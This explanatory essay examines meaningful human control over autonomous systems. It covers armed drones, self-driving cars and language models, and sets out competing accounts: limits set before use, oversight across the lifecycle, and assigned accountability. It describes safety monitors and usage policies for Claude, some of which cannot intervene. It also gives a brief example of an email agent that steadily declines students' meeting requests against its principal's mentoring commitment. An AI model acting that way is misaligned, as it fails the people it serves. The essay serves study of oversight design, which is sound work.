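# Meaningful human control over AI systems: built-in rules, lifecycle oversight and assigned accountability

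## Three accounts of what human control requires

Meaningful human control is the idea that people should keep enough influence over an autonomous or AI-driven system to shape what it does and to answer for the result. The idea began in the debate over autonomous weapons and has since spread to cars, hospitals and public offices. Few people reject the aim, but they disagree about what it requires. On one account, limits set before use are enough. Another requires human judgment at every stage from design to retirement, and a third requires above all that a named person answer for what the system does.

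The case of an armed drone shows where the three accounts differ. In 2011 the British Ministry of Defence described a drone that searches "a given area" for a particular type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who decides whether to attack. The ministry said it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors. This could be lawful if the controlling system properly assessed the principles of international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. Suppose an officer sends out such a drone with orders to destroy tanks, a search area ten kilometres square and two hours of flying time. The radio link fails, and an hour later the drone fires on a bulldozer. The person in control at that moment might be the officer who set the search area, an engineer who trained the software to recognise tanks, the operator who had lost contact with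 the drone, or nobody.

### Where the phrase came from

Article 36, a small British disarmament group, objected to the ministry's passage in terms that gave the debate its vocabulary. Its paper *Killer Robots* (2013) quoted the passage beside a promise ministers had made in Parliament that weapons would always remain under human control. The group published the paper on the day it hosted the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, according to its *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013). It argued that the promise meant little until someone defined control. A person will set some mission parameters for any autonomous weapon, the group wrote, "yet that alone is clearly not sufficient human control".

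Article 36 therefore asked for *meaningful* human control over individual attacks, and named three elements. The first and most detailed is that the operator and the planners need to know about the target area, why any specific object has come up as a target, the mission's objectives, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects in that place. Second, a person must start the attack by a positive action. Third, the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. The bulldozer strike seems to fail the first two requirements, since nobody knew why the drone had picked that vehicle and nobody started that attack. A defender could reply that the launch was the attack. The words "individual attacks" are therefore important, but not everyone who took up the phrase kept them. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, noted that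 without them the phrase could mean control over weapon systems, over their critical functions or over individual attacks, and urged people to say which they meant.

Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare* credits the phrase "meaningful human control" to Richard Moyes, the director of Article 36. Moyes and the political theorist Heather Roff explained the reasoning behind it in a briefing for diplomats, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016). They start from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control, and that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, does not exercise real control. They add that the word "meaningful" is mainly a placeholder for content that states still have to agree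 on.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a theory of meaningful human control in 2018, based on two conditions called tracking and tracing. Some later writing mistakenly credits them with the phrase "meaningful human control" as well. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) does this in its introduction, but correctly attributes the phrase to Article 36 a few pages later.

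### In, on and out of the loop

An older vocabulary describes the person's role when the weapon fires. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) used it to sort robotic weapons into three groups. With a human *in the loop*, the weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command, so the drone sends a picture of the bulldozer and waits. With a human *on the loop*, the drone can strike without a command, but an operator watches and can override it. With a human *out of the loop*, the weapon selects and strikes targets without any human input. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, uses "off the loop" for a system that nobody can guide or override after deployment. The drone in the example may have left its base with a person on the loop, but that person was out of the loop once the radio failed.

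The Pentagon's term "semi-autonomous" roughly corresponds to in-the-loop weapons and its term "operator-supervised" to on-the-loop weapons, as Just Security, an online journal of law and security, explained in July 2026. American doctrine defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) puts the Bullfrog in this category. The Bullfrog, which the US Marine Corps selected in July 2026, detects drones and automatically aims firearms at them.

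A person in the loop may have little influence over what a system does. Lena Trabucco, a scholar of international law writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, imagines a Reaper drone that spots enemy fighters in a vehicle and predicts that they will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds. It sends its operators a request to strike. The operator is still deciding when the drone fires with one second left, killing six noncombatants. The request for approval makes it look as if a person is in the loop, but the drone treats silence as consent, as a system with a person on the loop does. Fifteen seconds is too short even for that kind of supervision to work. Human Rights Watch (2013) had such cases in mind when it classed supervised weapons as fully autonomous if the supervision was too limited to matter.

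### Control, responsibility, accountability and liability

Writers on both sides often use these four words as if one brought the others with it.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines *control* as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It adds that whoever is in control must be able to change the goal later, and needs a working cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening. The officer with the dead radio lacks control by this definition, having set a goal that he or she can no longer change. *Meaningful human control* is a narrower idea. It is human influence that is informed, timely and effective enough to shape what the system does and to ground responsibility for it. A person can have control in the broader sense without responsibility, accountability or liability. For example, a five-year-old who steers a toy drone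 into a greenhouse controls it, but it would be unfair to blame the child, no tribunal will demand an explanation, and in many countries the child will not owe damages.

*Responsibility* is the moral relation that makes it fair to blame or credit someone for an outcome. For example, an engineer deserves blame if they knew that the recognition software confused bulldozers with tanks, told nobody, and left the firm years before the strike. But the engineer has no control over the drone, and may never be questioned or face a claim if the software's history stays secret.

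*Accountability* is the duty of an identified person or body to explain conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. A defence minister who takes office the day after a military strike has to explain it to parliament and may lose the post over it, even though the minister had no control over the strike, did nothing blameworthy and incurred no debt.

*Liability* is a legal duty to pay or be punished, and it can apply without fault. If the law makes drone owners pay for all damage on the ground, an owner must pay for a farmer's damaged roof even when lightning brought the drone down. The insurer pays without anyone having to explain the crash.

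Existing law ties some of these together. As Roff and Moyes point out, a commander answers for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes only if the commander had effective control over them. Punishing a commander for the crimes of people outside that control would be strict liability. In workplaces, however, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running AI systems that write software, describes people who were blamed because they were nearest, even though they had no authority to halt an action, no view of what was going on, no tools to change it or no time to step in. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites a legal analysis that calls such a person a "liability sponge", someone held responsible for failures that he or she could not realistically have prevented.

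### What each account asks of the drone

**Limits set beforehand.** Wood argues that soldiers control weapons such as artillery shells and anti-tank mines through what they decide before release and how well they know the weapon, even though they can't call back a shell or approve each mine's explosion. Wood compares these weapons to a thermostat. A person who sets it to 72°F still determines the temperature, although the device switches the heating on and off. On this account, control depends mainly on who writes the rules that the weapon follows, which Wood, borrowing from Sean Welsh, calls the "policy loop". It matters much less whether anyone is present in the "firing loop", where the weapon carries out those rules.

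The officer can write those rules by limiting the weapon's range or operating time, or by choosing where and when to use it. A drone with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away, and one that shuts down after an hour cannot fire later. Wood's own example is an anti-tank weapon whose radar, acoustic and seismic sensors distinguish tanks from cars but not from heavy farm or construction machinery. A careful officer keeps it away from farmland and building sites, or uses it at night, when farmers are asleep but tanks may still be operating. On this account, the officer was in control when the drone hit the bulldozer. If the square contained a building site, the officer used that control negligently but did not lose it.

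The account permits the drone to fire with no radio link, but it requires the officer to act in good faith, know the drone's weaknesses and set the square and the hours to suit them. It also rules out software that goes on learning during the flight. Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013) reproduces a Commons debate in which a British minister similarly said that some defensive systems could run automatically, but that a person always set the parameters. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, puts the idea in more legal terms and considers whether people could use a prior contract to authorise a system's future actions in operations that run too fast or too slowly for anyone to supervise as they happen.

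**Oversight across the lifecycle.** The officer who draws the square depends on work that other people did years before. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* describes control as a series of human judgments spread over the weapon's whole life. Developers choose the training data and design the screen. Commanders decide whether to deploy the weapon, where and under what constraints, and they see to training, maintenance and a new legal review after a substantial change. Operators guide the weapon, observe it and break off an attack. In some ways operators have the least control, because they tire, trust the machine too readily and cannot keep pace with it. Trabucco reaches a similar view from Article 36's own elements. She writes for the Modern War Institute that the law of armed conflict already requires the information they call for, and that having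 a human trigger every attack gives up the advantage of autonomy, so control has to be sought at earlier stages. She does not claim that the stages together amount to meaningful control.

So several people each had partial control of the drone, some of them before it was built. This account requires that the training data include bulldozers, that lawyers work with the engineers from the beginning, that the commander know how often the software errs and in what conditions, and that the operator's screen show uncertainty. If those judgments were sound, the drone may fire without approval. Under this account, a well-drawn square would not make up for a recogniser that nobody had tested against construction machinery. In March 2026, more than seventy states at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons supported a binding standard of control over the whole lifecycle, according to the Lieber Institute's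 *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

**Assigned accountability.** The United States opposes "meaningful human control" as a standard. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Michael Horowitz (2025), whose Pentagon office rewrote the American policy on autonomous weapons in 2023, explains that the phrase implies a degree of supervision that many precision-guided weapons already in service do not meet, and that talk of humans in the loop adds to the confusion. The policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, instead calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz pictures a missile that flies beyond the reach of radio signals, switches on its seeker and picks out an enemy aircraft by computer vision. Nobody can overrule it after launch, but the commander who authorised the use of force and the operator who fired the missile are accountable for their decisions.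 Horowitz argues that the same is true of the radar-guided missiles that pilots fire today.

This account requires that a person be answerable for what an AI system does, partly because people who expect to answer for failures take more care beforehand. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a scientist trusted with a costly computer simulation, who is careful because a shortcut could damage the scientist's own future. An AI system has no such future to protect, so the incentive has to act on the people around it. For uses other than weapons, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes a "responsibility map" for laboratories that let AI run experiments. Before the system starts, the institution writes down who may authorise each class of experiment, who can suspend the system, who investigates failures and who is legally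 and ethically accountable.

Under this account, the drone must first pass the testing and legal review that the directive requires of any such weapon. A commander must then make an informed decision to use force and be named as responsible for it. There is no fixed minimum of supervision. The people accountable for the strike judge how much the drone needs, which might be very little over open sea and a great deal over a city. At the March talks, the American delegation rejected the words "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, the Lieber Institute reports.

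### From weapons to other fields

The phrase soon spread beyond weapons. Wood lists medicine and driverless vehicles among the fields that have adopted it, and expects answers developed for war to apply there with some changes, since few civilian uses are riskier. Liu and Xu apply it to driving, diagnosis and the courts. They write that a doctor who disputes a diagnostic system's conclusion must be able to change it, and that the change must take effect. For driverless cars, they place the human decision much earlier, arguing that society, and not the programmer alone, should decide whether the car protects its passengers or pedestrians first. In public administration, the demand is usually called human oversight. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, including software that authorities use to decide who receives welfare benefits.

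People in industry also use the loop terms. Nearly all the people interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), who came from several industries, described a human in the loop as the present default, and many expected to move to a human on the loop. One interviewee, speaking of the energy industry, wanted people in the loop at the start and thought companies could "incrementally release the human" as confidence in a system grew.

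## Deciding what human control is for

Anyone putting a system under human control must first decide what the control is for, because the purpose affects what to build. If the army wants to prevent mistakes like the drone firing on the bulldozer, it could add an operator with a good camera, but a better sensor might prevent more of them. If the aim is to have someone to hold responsible, the officer who launched the drone might be enough, provided the officer knew what it could and could not recognise. If the aim is that no machine should decide to kill, a person has to choose the vehicle to fire on, even with a better sensor and a well-informed officer.

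The philosopher Jovana Davidovic argues in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* (2022) that human judgment should take different forms depending on whether people want it for safety, responsibility or dignity. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, the lawyer Amoroso and the philosopher of science Tamburrini turn the same aims into three roles for the person who shares control with a weapon. A "fail-safe actor" stops a malfunctioning weapon from hitting civilians. An "accountability attractor" is closely enough involved that a court could convict someone if the weapon did what would otherwise be a war crime. A "moral agency enactor" keeps machines from making decisions about people's lives, bodies and property. Amoroso and Tamburrini consider control meaningful only if people fill all three roles.

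### What each purpose requires

The case for a human fail-safe actor holds even if people make more mistakes than machines, as long as they make different ones. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite tests in which image-recognition systems mistook school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. Even a weapon that outperforms soldiers on average could therefore make a disastrous mistake that a soldier would have caught.

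Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that users should defer to a reliable system by default but hold back in four situations: the question lies outside the field in which the system has proved itself, the system shows bias or repeated errors, an equally reliable expert or system disagrees, or the user has evidence that the system probably did not consider. Because users may have such evidence, Lange rejects the argument that they should never overrule the system since their own weaker judgment can only make them less accurate. An operator who knows about a building site in the search area may have evidence of this kind, but one who knows only what the drone reports has little to add.

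Tests are therefore needed to show whether a person reduces errors. Davidovic mentions ship defences that react at superhuman speed, and swarms of hundreds of drones that share information and change their behaviour in flight. If such a system works better when nobody approves its targets, safety is not a reason to keep the approver. Testing can also weaken human control. Armies test a weapon together with its operators, and when the two perform badly together, developers often change the screen or the training. Davidovic imagines testers who distrust an accurate targeting program whenever the target is next to something that looks like a school bus. The developers remove the distracting detail from the screen, and the testers then correctly rely on the program. The results improve, but the testers now see less that could lead them to disagree with the program.

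A person who is there to bear responsibility must be able to foresee what the weapon will do. War crimes require intent or knowledge, so a commander whose weapon does something bizarre can plead that nobody could have predicted it. The programmers, the manufacturer and the lawyers who reviewed the weapon can each plead something similar. Amoroso and Tamburrini borrow a test from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. A commander controls an outcome if there is an order that, in all relevantly similar situations, would bring the outcome about, and the outcome would not happen in those situations without the order. The commander must therefore be confident that the real battlefield resembles the one they expected. That is much harder in a town, where the enemy may move a mobile radar next to a school, than on the open sea. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that making the state pay for all damage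 would not solve the problem, because compensation repairs a loss but does not condemn a wrong as criminal law does.

The claim that only people may decide to kill is harder to settle by testing. Amoroso and Tamburrini quote the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who writes that when an autonomous weapon attacks, in a fundamental sense nobody decides whether the target lives or dies, and that this is deeply disrespectful. Davidovic is not persuaded. One soldier might target a person in enemy uniform who is carrying a rocket launcher towards a friendly base, while another sets the base's defences to fire at anyone who fits that description. If the information is equally good, Davidovic sees no moral difference between the two except which method works better.

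This is a good argument against the idea that distance from the trigger matters in itself, since a gunner who shells a trench does not consider each soldier in it either. The argument is less convincing against Sparrow, because someone looking at one approaching fighter can decide to spare that fighter even when the law permits the shot, while the person who wrote the description cannot.

### Matching the level of control to the weapon

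Amoroso and Tamburrini reject any single rule for all weapons because the purposes of control have different requirements. The Dutch government placed control in the planning of an attack, which may work for a target known in advance but not for one that appears later. A ban on all autonomy would outlaw Iron Dome and similar missile defences that hardly anyone objects to. A human veto on every weapon would become a formality as attacks got faster, and people tend to trust decisions a machine has already made.

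They propose a set of if-then rules instead. The "if" part describes what the weapon does, where, and how. The "what" covers whether it attacks or defends, whether people chose its targets in advance, and whether those targets are people, crewed vehicles or objects. The "where" covers how predictable the surroundings are and whether civilians may be present. The "how" covers features that make a weapon harder to predict, such as learned behaviour, swarming or circling for hours in search of a target. The "then" part assigns one of five levels of control, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

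| Level | Division of work | When the scheme permits it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Always |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses | Always |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | If states agree, for targets that people chose during planning, or for attacks on people in places without civilians, such as deserts and the high seas |
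| 4 | A program selects and attacks, and a person can override it | If states agree, for purely defensive weapons aimed at objects |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks with no further human involvement | Never, unless the limits on area and time are so tight that the choice of target is really a person's |

Levels 1 and 2 apply by default to any weapon for which states have not agreed an exception. The drone in the example circles for two hours, finds its own targets, attacks crewed vehicles and flies over a square that may contain a building site. A person would therefore have to choose each target, and the drone would have to hold its fire if the radio failed. The officer's square and time limit might be enough for Wood, but they are not enough here.

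In one mode, the British Brimstone missile searches for targets inside a "kill box" that an operator has marked out. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this a borderline case but conclude that the missile, rather than the operator, makes the targeting decision. They see a salvo fired at one specific line of tanks differently, even if the missiles coordinate to avoid hitting the same tank, because a person has already chosen the tanks. An earlier Brimstone had only the autonomous mode, which did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that let a person select the target with a laser.

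Roff and Moyes doubted that anyone could specify in detail the right level of control for every use, because so much depends on context. The strict default partly addresses this doubt, since nobody has to foresee every case, but each exception then requires agreement between states, which is hard to get. Commanders can already vary the level of human control over a single weapon system. Davidovic describes the Aegis ship-defence system, which has four levels of autonomy. The commander can choose one level for one kind of threat and require human approval for another kind, depending on where the ship is and what it might encounter.

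### Tracking and tracing

The five levels describe control by what a person does around the time of an attack. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) instead describes it by how the system's behaviour relates to people's reasons and understanding, wherever those people are.

They start from a theory of moral responsibility that the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998, which holds that people are responsible for an action if they have "guidance control" over it. The process that produces the action must respond to reasons, which means that in a broad enough range of circumstances it would lead the person to recognise a strong reason to act differently and to act on it. The process must also be the person's own, meaning that he or she has taken responsibility for it. Someone with agoraphobia may see every reason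 to help an injured person in the street and still be unable to go out, so the process does not respond to reasons as it should. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons very well, but the reasons are somebody else's. A person who chooses to settle an important question by tossing a coin, however, is still responsible for the decision.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven then treat the machine as part of the process through which people act. They turn the demand that this process respond to reasons into the *tracking* condition, and the demand that it be someone's own into the *tracing* condition.

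For tracking they borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if it would change with the facts. Let P be the statement that there are children at the target, and let M be the drone's method of finding out. M tracks P if two things hold:

- if P were false, M would not report P;
- if P were true, M would report P.

A good record does not guarantee this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that distinguished photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without error by detecting snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Perfect reliability is not required to meet the condition, so someone has to decide how reliable the system must be for its purpose.

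The system must track people's moral reasons as well as the facts. If the figures at the target were young men carrying explosives rather than children, the commander's reasons might change, and the drone's behaviour should change with them. A system must "demonstrably and verifiably" respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, however much software and machinery separate people from the result.

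Tracing starts from the case of a drunk driver, who may be unable to drive properly at the time of the crash but is responsible because of the earlier choice to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to machines that many people design and use. They require that at least one of those people understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately blame them for those effects.

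Tracing requires at least one person who both understands what the weapon can do and accepts responsibility for its use. If the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, nobody satisfies the condition. An organisation cannot fix this by giving a commander a stricter legal duty. The weapon is still outside meaningful human control if the commander lacks the training to grasp what it does, or does not feel that its actions are his or her own.

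### One car that fails and one that passes

A later distinction between near and distant reasons helps in applying these conditions. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) takes it from work by Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio. A near reason concerns the next action, such as the intention to brake now. A distant reason is broader and further from any single action, such as a plan to get home safely, a professional commitment or a social rule. A machine can follow every near reason and still fail to follow the distant ones.

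Imagine a car that steers itself on motorways while the driver watches the road. A driver who wants to get home safely turns on the automatic mode and is soon reading messages. A white lorry crosses ahead, but the software classifies it as sky, as happened in a fatal crash in 2016, and the car drives on at full speed. The car follows the driver's near reasons, since it took over when asked and would slow at a touch of the brake. But it would behave the same way on an empty road, so it tracks neither the lorry nor the driver's plan to get home safely. Tracing fails too, because the engineers knew that the camera had trouble detecting pale objects against a bright sky but thought that the terms of use made any crash the driver's problem. The driver accepted those terms but believed that the car could detect lorries.

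In a second design, the car has another sensor that detects the lorry, and it brakes for a lorry but not for an empty road. It offers the automatic mode only on roads where the manufacturer has tested it. It checks whether the driver is watching, and if the driver ignores a warning, it slows down and stops in the emergency lane. The driver has practised taking over and knows when the system fails. The engineer who approved the design knows the test results and expects to answer for them. This car passes both conditions, at least on those roads, even though it does more of the driving than the first one.

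Researchers have begun to turn these conditions into tests. Some driving models work directly from camera images without readable intermediate steps, so an inspector cannot look inside them for the reasons they follow. *CARE-Drive* (2026) instead tests whether such models' decisions change systematically when they receive explicit human reasons. This suits tracking, which concerns what a system would do if circumstances were different. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) compares two ways of sharing control between driver and car, combining measurements of behaviour with questionnaires about how much control drivers felt they had. Questionnaires alone would not be enough, since the driver in the first car probably felt in control too.

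### Whose reasons should count?

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, but it does not specify which reasons or people are relevant. A driver rushing to hospital has a reason to break the speed limit, and so does a driver who is merely late, while legislators, passengers and pedestrians have reasons to keep the car slow. Two engineers could therefore accept the theory and still disagree about whether the same car is under control. Worse, almost any system tracks somebody's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that an indiscriminate weapon satisfies both the tracking and tracing conditions when a commander knowingly uses it for an unlawful attack.

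They accept that the theory leaves this open. Meaningful human control is necessary for a system to be good but does not make it good, though somebody is at least clearly to blame for the unlawful attack. Which reasons count is a moral question that designers have to answer for each setting before they build. A car, they suggest, should follow all official traffic rules and some unwritten conventions, but perhaps not one driver's peculiar reading of them. A care robot should respond more readily to a user's distress than a robot in a shop. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) treats this flexibility as an advantage over fixed ethical rules, because people adapt their reasons to the situation.

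The distinction between near and distant reasons helps to sort the candidates but not to choose between them. Another proposal is that a system should track the reasons that count in favour of an action, whether or not they motivate anyone. Baum and colleagues credit this proposal to the philosopher Veluwenkamp, who also saw a problem with it. If a good reason is a reason for everybody, as many consequentialists think, tracking it cannot show whose control the system is under.

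Baum and colleagues reply that people's roles determine whose reasons count. Their example is an AI agent that handles correspondence for the head of a research group. The agent has a decent reason for each meeting it declines, such as a full diary, but over a week most of the refusals go to students, who tend to ask at short notice. As the students' supervisor, the head is committed to mentoring them, and the agent has failed to track that commitment. The head has this commitment because of the role, even if mentoring is good for everyone.

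This works well for an assistant with one employer but is less helpful when roles conflict. Baum and colleagues acknowledge this, giving the example of a student who urgently needs time on the day a funder expects a report. They also limit their answer to systems that act for someone with an identifiable role. A pedestrian has no role in running the car, so the reasons to protect the pedestrian have to come from the law or from the duties of the driver and the manufacturer. The objection therefore still holds in a weaker form. Tracking can show whether a system responds to a given set of reasons, but somebody first has to choose the set and defend the choice.

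### Control with nobody at the controls

If control depends on tracking and tracing, a system can be under human control while nobody is operating it. The people whose reasons it follows may be legislators or engineers, and the person who understands it may have finished work before it started. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a proposal that commanders keep control of an autonomous weapon if they follow NATO's targeting procedures, even if nobody takes part in the attack itself. They agree that control does not require closeness in time or space, but they doubt that the procedures are enough. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, lists what a general would have to consider before launching such a weapon. The list includes its accuracy and explosive power, whether it could comply with the law in that particular place, whether staff could switch it off at once, whether the enemy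 could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained. A general can sign off on every item without knowing enough to judge them.

Chin and colleagues likewise hold that being in control doesn't require actively controlling every component all the time, since no system can counter everything its environment may do. But their definition does require that someone can still change the goal, so a drone whose radio has failed is out of control. Under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition, the same drone could be under control if it tracked the right reasons well enough.

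An operator can also be present and still lack control, like the driver of the first car, who had a working brake within reach. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give several ways this can happen. The operator may influence one part of the process but not the part that matters most morally, or may have too little information or too few options. The operator may also be unable to react properly in the circumstances, or may not know what the system can do.

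Amoroso and Tamburrini nevertheless rule out almost every weapon that attacks without further human involvement, and the difference comes from what they want control for. Tracking helps prevent errors and tracing helps ensure that someone can be held responsible, but neither condition requires a person to decide on any particular killing. A weapon could meet both conditions and still be objectionable to someone who wants human control for the sake of dignity. That objection is much weaker against a car, because cars are not deployed to kill.

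## Setting limits in the system before use

People can first control a system before it is switched on, by deciding what it will be unable or forbidden to do. These decisions matter most for a system that nobody will be watching, because nobody will make further decisions once it is running. The limits range from a fuel tank too small to get the system to the next town to a written principle that shapes how a language model answers, and some are much more reliable than others.

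### Operating limits

The simplest limits are physical, and they do not depend on the software working correctly. Wood points out that a weapon carrying a single grenade cannot bring down a multi-storey building, and that a weapon without ordinary cameras cannot pick out people by race.

Other limits are settings that the software checks before it acts. An officer might allow the drone to fire only inside the ten-kilometre square, only for two hours, only at tanks, and no more than five times. The software compares the drone's position with a stored boundary, reads a clock, and counts the attacks. To check the target type, it has to compare what the sensors detect with a description of a tank.

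The limits on time and number of attacks rely on clocks and counters, which rarely fail. The area limit relies on navigation signals that an enemy can jam, and the target limit relies on the recognition software, the part most likely to make errors. The drone can therefore stay inside its permitted area, stop on time and attack only five times, but still hit five bulldozers that the software misidentified as permitted targets.

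Wood accepts that some risk in target selection may be unavoidable and suggests ways to reduce it. The officer can require the radar, acoustic and seismic sensors all to indicate a tank, raise the confidence level the software must reach, or load a list of markings that the drone must never attack. But stricter settings also make the drone miss real targets. A tank crossing soft ground produces little seismic signal, so a drone that requires a detection from every sensor may never fire there, and the officer might sensibly switch off the seismic sensor. Where tanks and heavy civilian vehicles mix, the officer would want more sensors, perhaps including a camera. The draft text that states are negotiating in Geneva relies on similar limits, as do permits that confine driverless cars to certain roads.

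### Legal rules as a check on each attack

An area limit takes no account of what the drone finds inside the area. In 2007 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed software that would check each attack against the law. Arkin called it an "ethical governor", after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. One part of the robot proposes an action, and the governor sits between that part and the weapons. It contains constraints that people have translated from the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement into logical statements, and it applies them in order:

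1. If the evidence indicates that the attack would break a prohibition, such as the one on attacking cultural property, the governor blocks it.
2. If no prohibition applies, the governor still blocks the attack unless the robot's orders positively require it.
3. If the orders do require it, the software estimates the harm to civilians and looks for a weapon and a firing position that would keep this harm acceptable for a target of that importance. If it finds none, the robot does not fire.

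Arkin's group tested the governor in a simulation of a 2006 case in which an American drone photographed Taliban fighters gathered at a funeral. The governor blocked an attack because the fighters were in a cemetery.

Because the governor holds fire by default, a gap in its list of prohibitions is less dangerous. But the governor depends on the facts it receives. If the drone's software reports a bulldozer as a tank, the governor checks an attack on a tank and permits it. In the simulation, the governor did not have to recognise a cemetery from raw camera images, and people had set in advance how much civilian harm each level of military importance could justify.

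### Written principles for language models

People can ask a language model about almost anything, so no list of forbidden actions would be long enough. Developers instead write principles in ordinary language and train the model on them. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described one method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). The model answers harmful requests, criticises each answer against a principle and rewrites it. The researchers then train the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model picks the answer in each pair that better fits a principle. The researchers use these choices to train a separate model that scores answers, and then train the original model to earn higher scores.

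Training on the written principles changes the numbers inside the model that determine what it tends to write. As a result, the model can apply a principle to a request that nobody anticipated, but it follows the principle only with some probability. Arkin's governor, by contrast, checks each action and can block it.

Companies therefore add other safeguards. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin distinguished three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude. Training makes the model follow human values and intentions more reliably. Separate safeguards detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Customers also agree to a usage policy that prohibits certain uses.

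Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but the monitor cannot intervene and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The usage policy for the American military is purely contractual. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it and cannot directly see how the military uses the model. A contractual limit like this restricts the customer rather than the system, so it works only if the customer complies.

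### Wood's argument for control without a watcher

Wood argues that limits set beforehand preserve control and responsibility, starting from the claim that machines do not decide anything. In Wood's view, they turn inputs into outputs, so the results are the doing of the person who starts the machine. This claim gives the argument little support by itself, because someone could accept it and still ask whether that person had any idea what the outputs would be.

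The comparison with artillery and anti-tank mines supports Wood's claim that control does not require anyone to be present. A rule requiring people to control each attack might even prohibit a simple weapon that scatters several warheads, since nobody can foresee the exact conditions when the warheads separate.

However, artillery is not a close comparison, because a shell lands within minutes at a place the gunner chose, while the drone searches for two hours and finds its own target. Mines do wait for a target, but they also harm people after the fighting ends, which is why most states have banned anti-personnel mines. Wood accepts that precautions must increase with the time and distance between launch and strike.

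The most secure part of the argument is the next step, that limits narrow what can happen. Some risk remains, but Wood argues that people can have control despite risk. A soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing may not know whether civilians are inside and cannot steer the fragments, but still controls the grenade. In Wood's view, even a person who fires a gun blindly into the air has meaningful control of it and is using it criminally.

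The gun example makes control too easy to achieve. If the blind shooter has meaningful control, the neighbours know whom to blame but not whether they are safe. Elsewhere, Wood requires more than launching a weapon. The person must also know it well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do and set suitable limits. The argument depends on this knowledge, because an officer who knows only that the software is right 95% of the time cannot tell which places to avoid.

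Wood also argues that a system can be under control without tracking its user's moral reasons. In one example, a thermostat senses how warm its owner feels. The owner comes to work in a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the office, and a visiting colleague with a medical condition may fall ill. Wood says the thermostat was under control and the owner forgot about the colleague. Wood adds that international law does not require weapons to respond to reasons, because the law addresses the people who use the weapons.

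This argument is persuasive when the user could have thought of the reason beforehand, as the thermostat's owner could. But some reasons arise only after launch. If a tank crew climbs out and surrenders during the second hour, the officer has not overlooked anything, yet neither the officer nor the drone can respond.

Finally, Wood distinguishes systems that extend a person's will from systems to which people hand it over. Software that recommends targets may belong to the second group even when a person approves every strike, because the person sees the recommendation first and may defer to it. The user of an autonomous weapon, by contrast, has to think through the whole attack in advance. A careful officer would do so, but planning software could also suggest the area and hours for the attack, and a hurried officer could accept them with as little thought as an analyst who approves a recommended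 target.

### What a limit of five attacks achieves

Suppose the officer cannot improve the software but can limit each drone to five attacks. For illustration, assume each attack has a 95% chance of being correct, independently of the others. The chance that all five are correct is 0.95⁵, or about 77.4%, so the chance of at least one wrong attack is about 22.6%. A drone that uses all five attacks makes 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 wrong ones on average, so an army that sends out 200 such drones should expect about 50 wrong attacks.

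| Attacks allowed per drone | Chance that a drone makes at least one wrong attack | Expected wrong attacks by 200 drones | Expected correct attacks by 200 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 10 | 190 |
| 5 | 22.6% | 50 | 950 |
| 20 | 64.2% | 200 | 3,800 |

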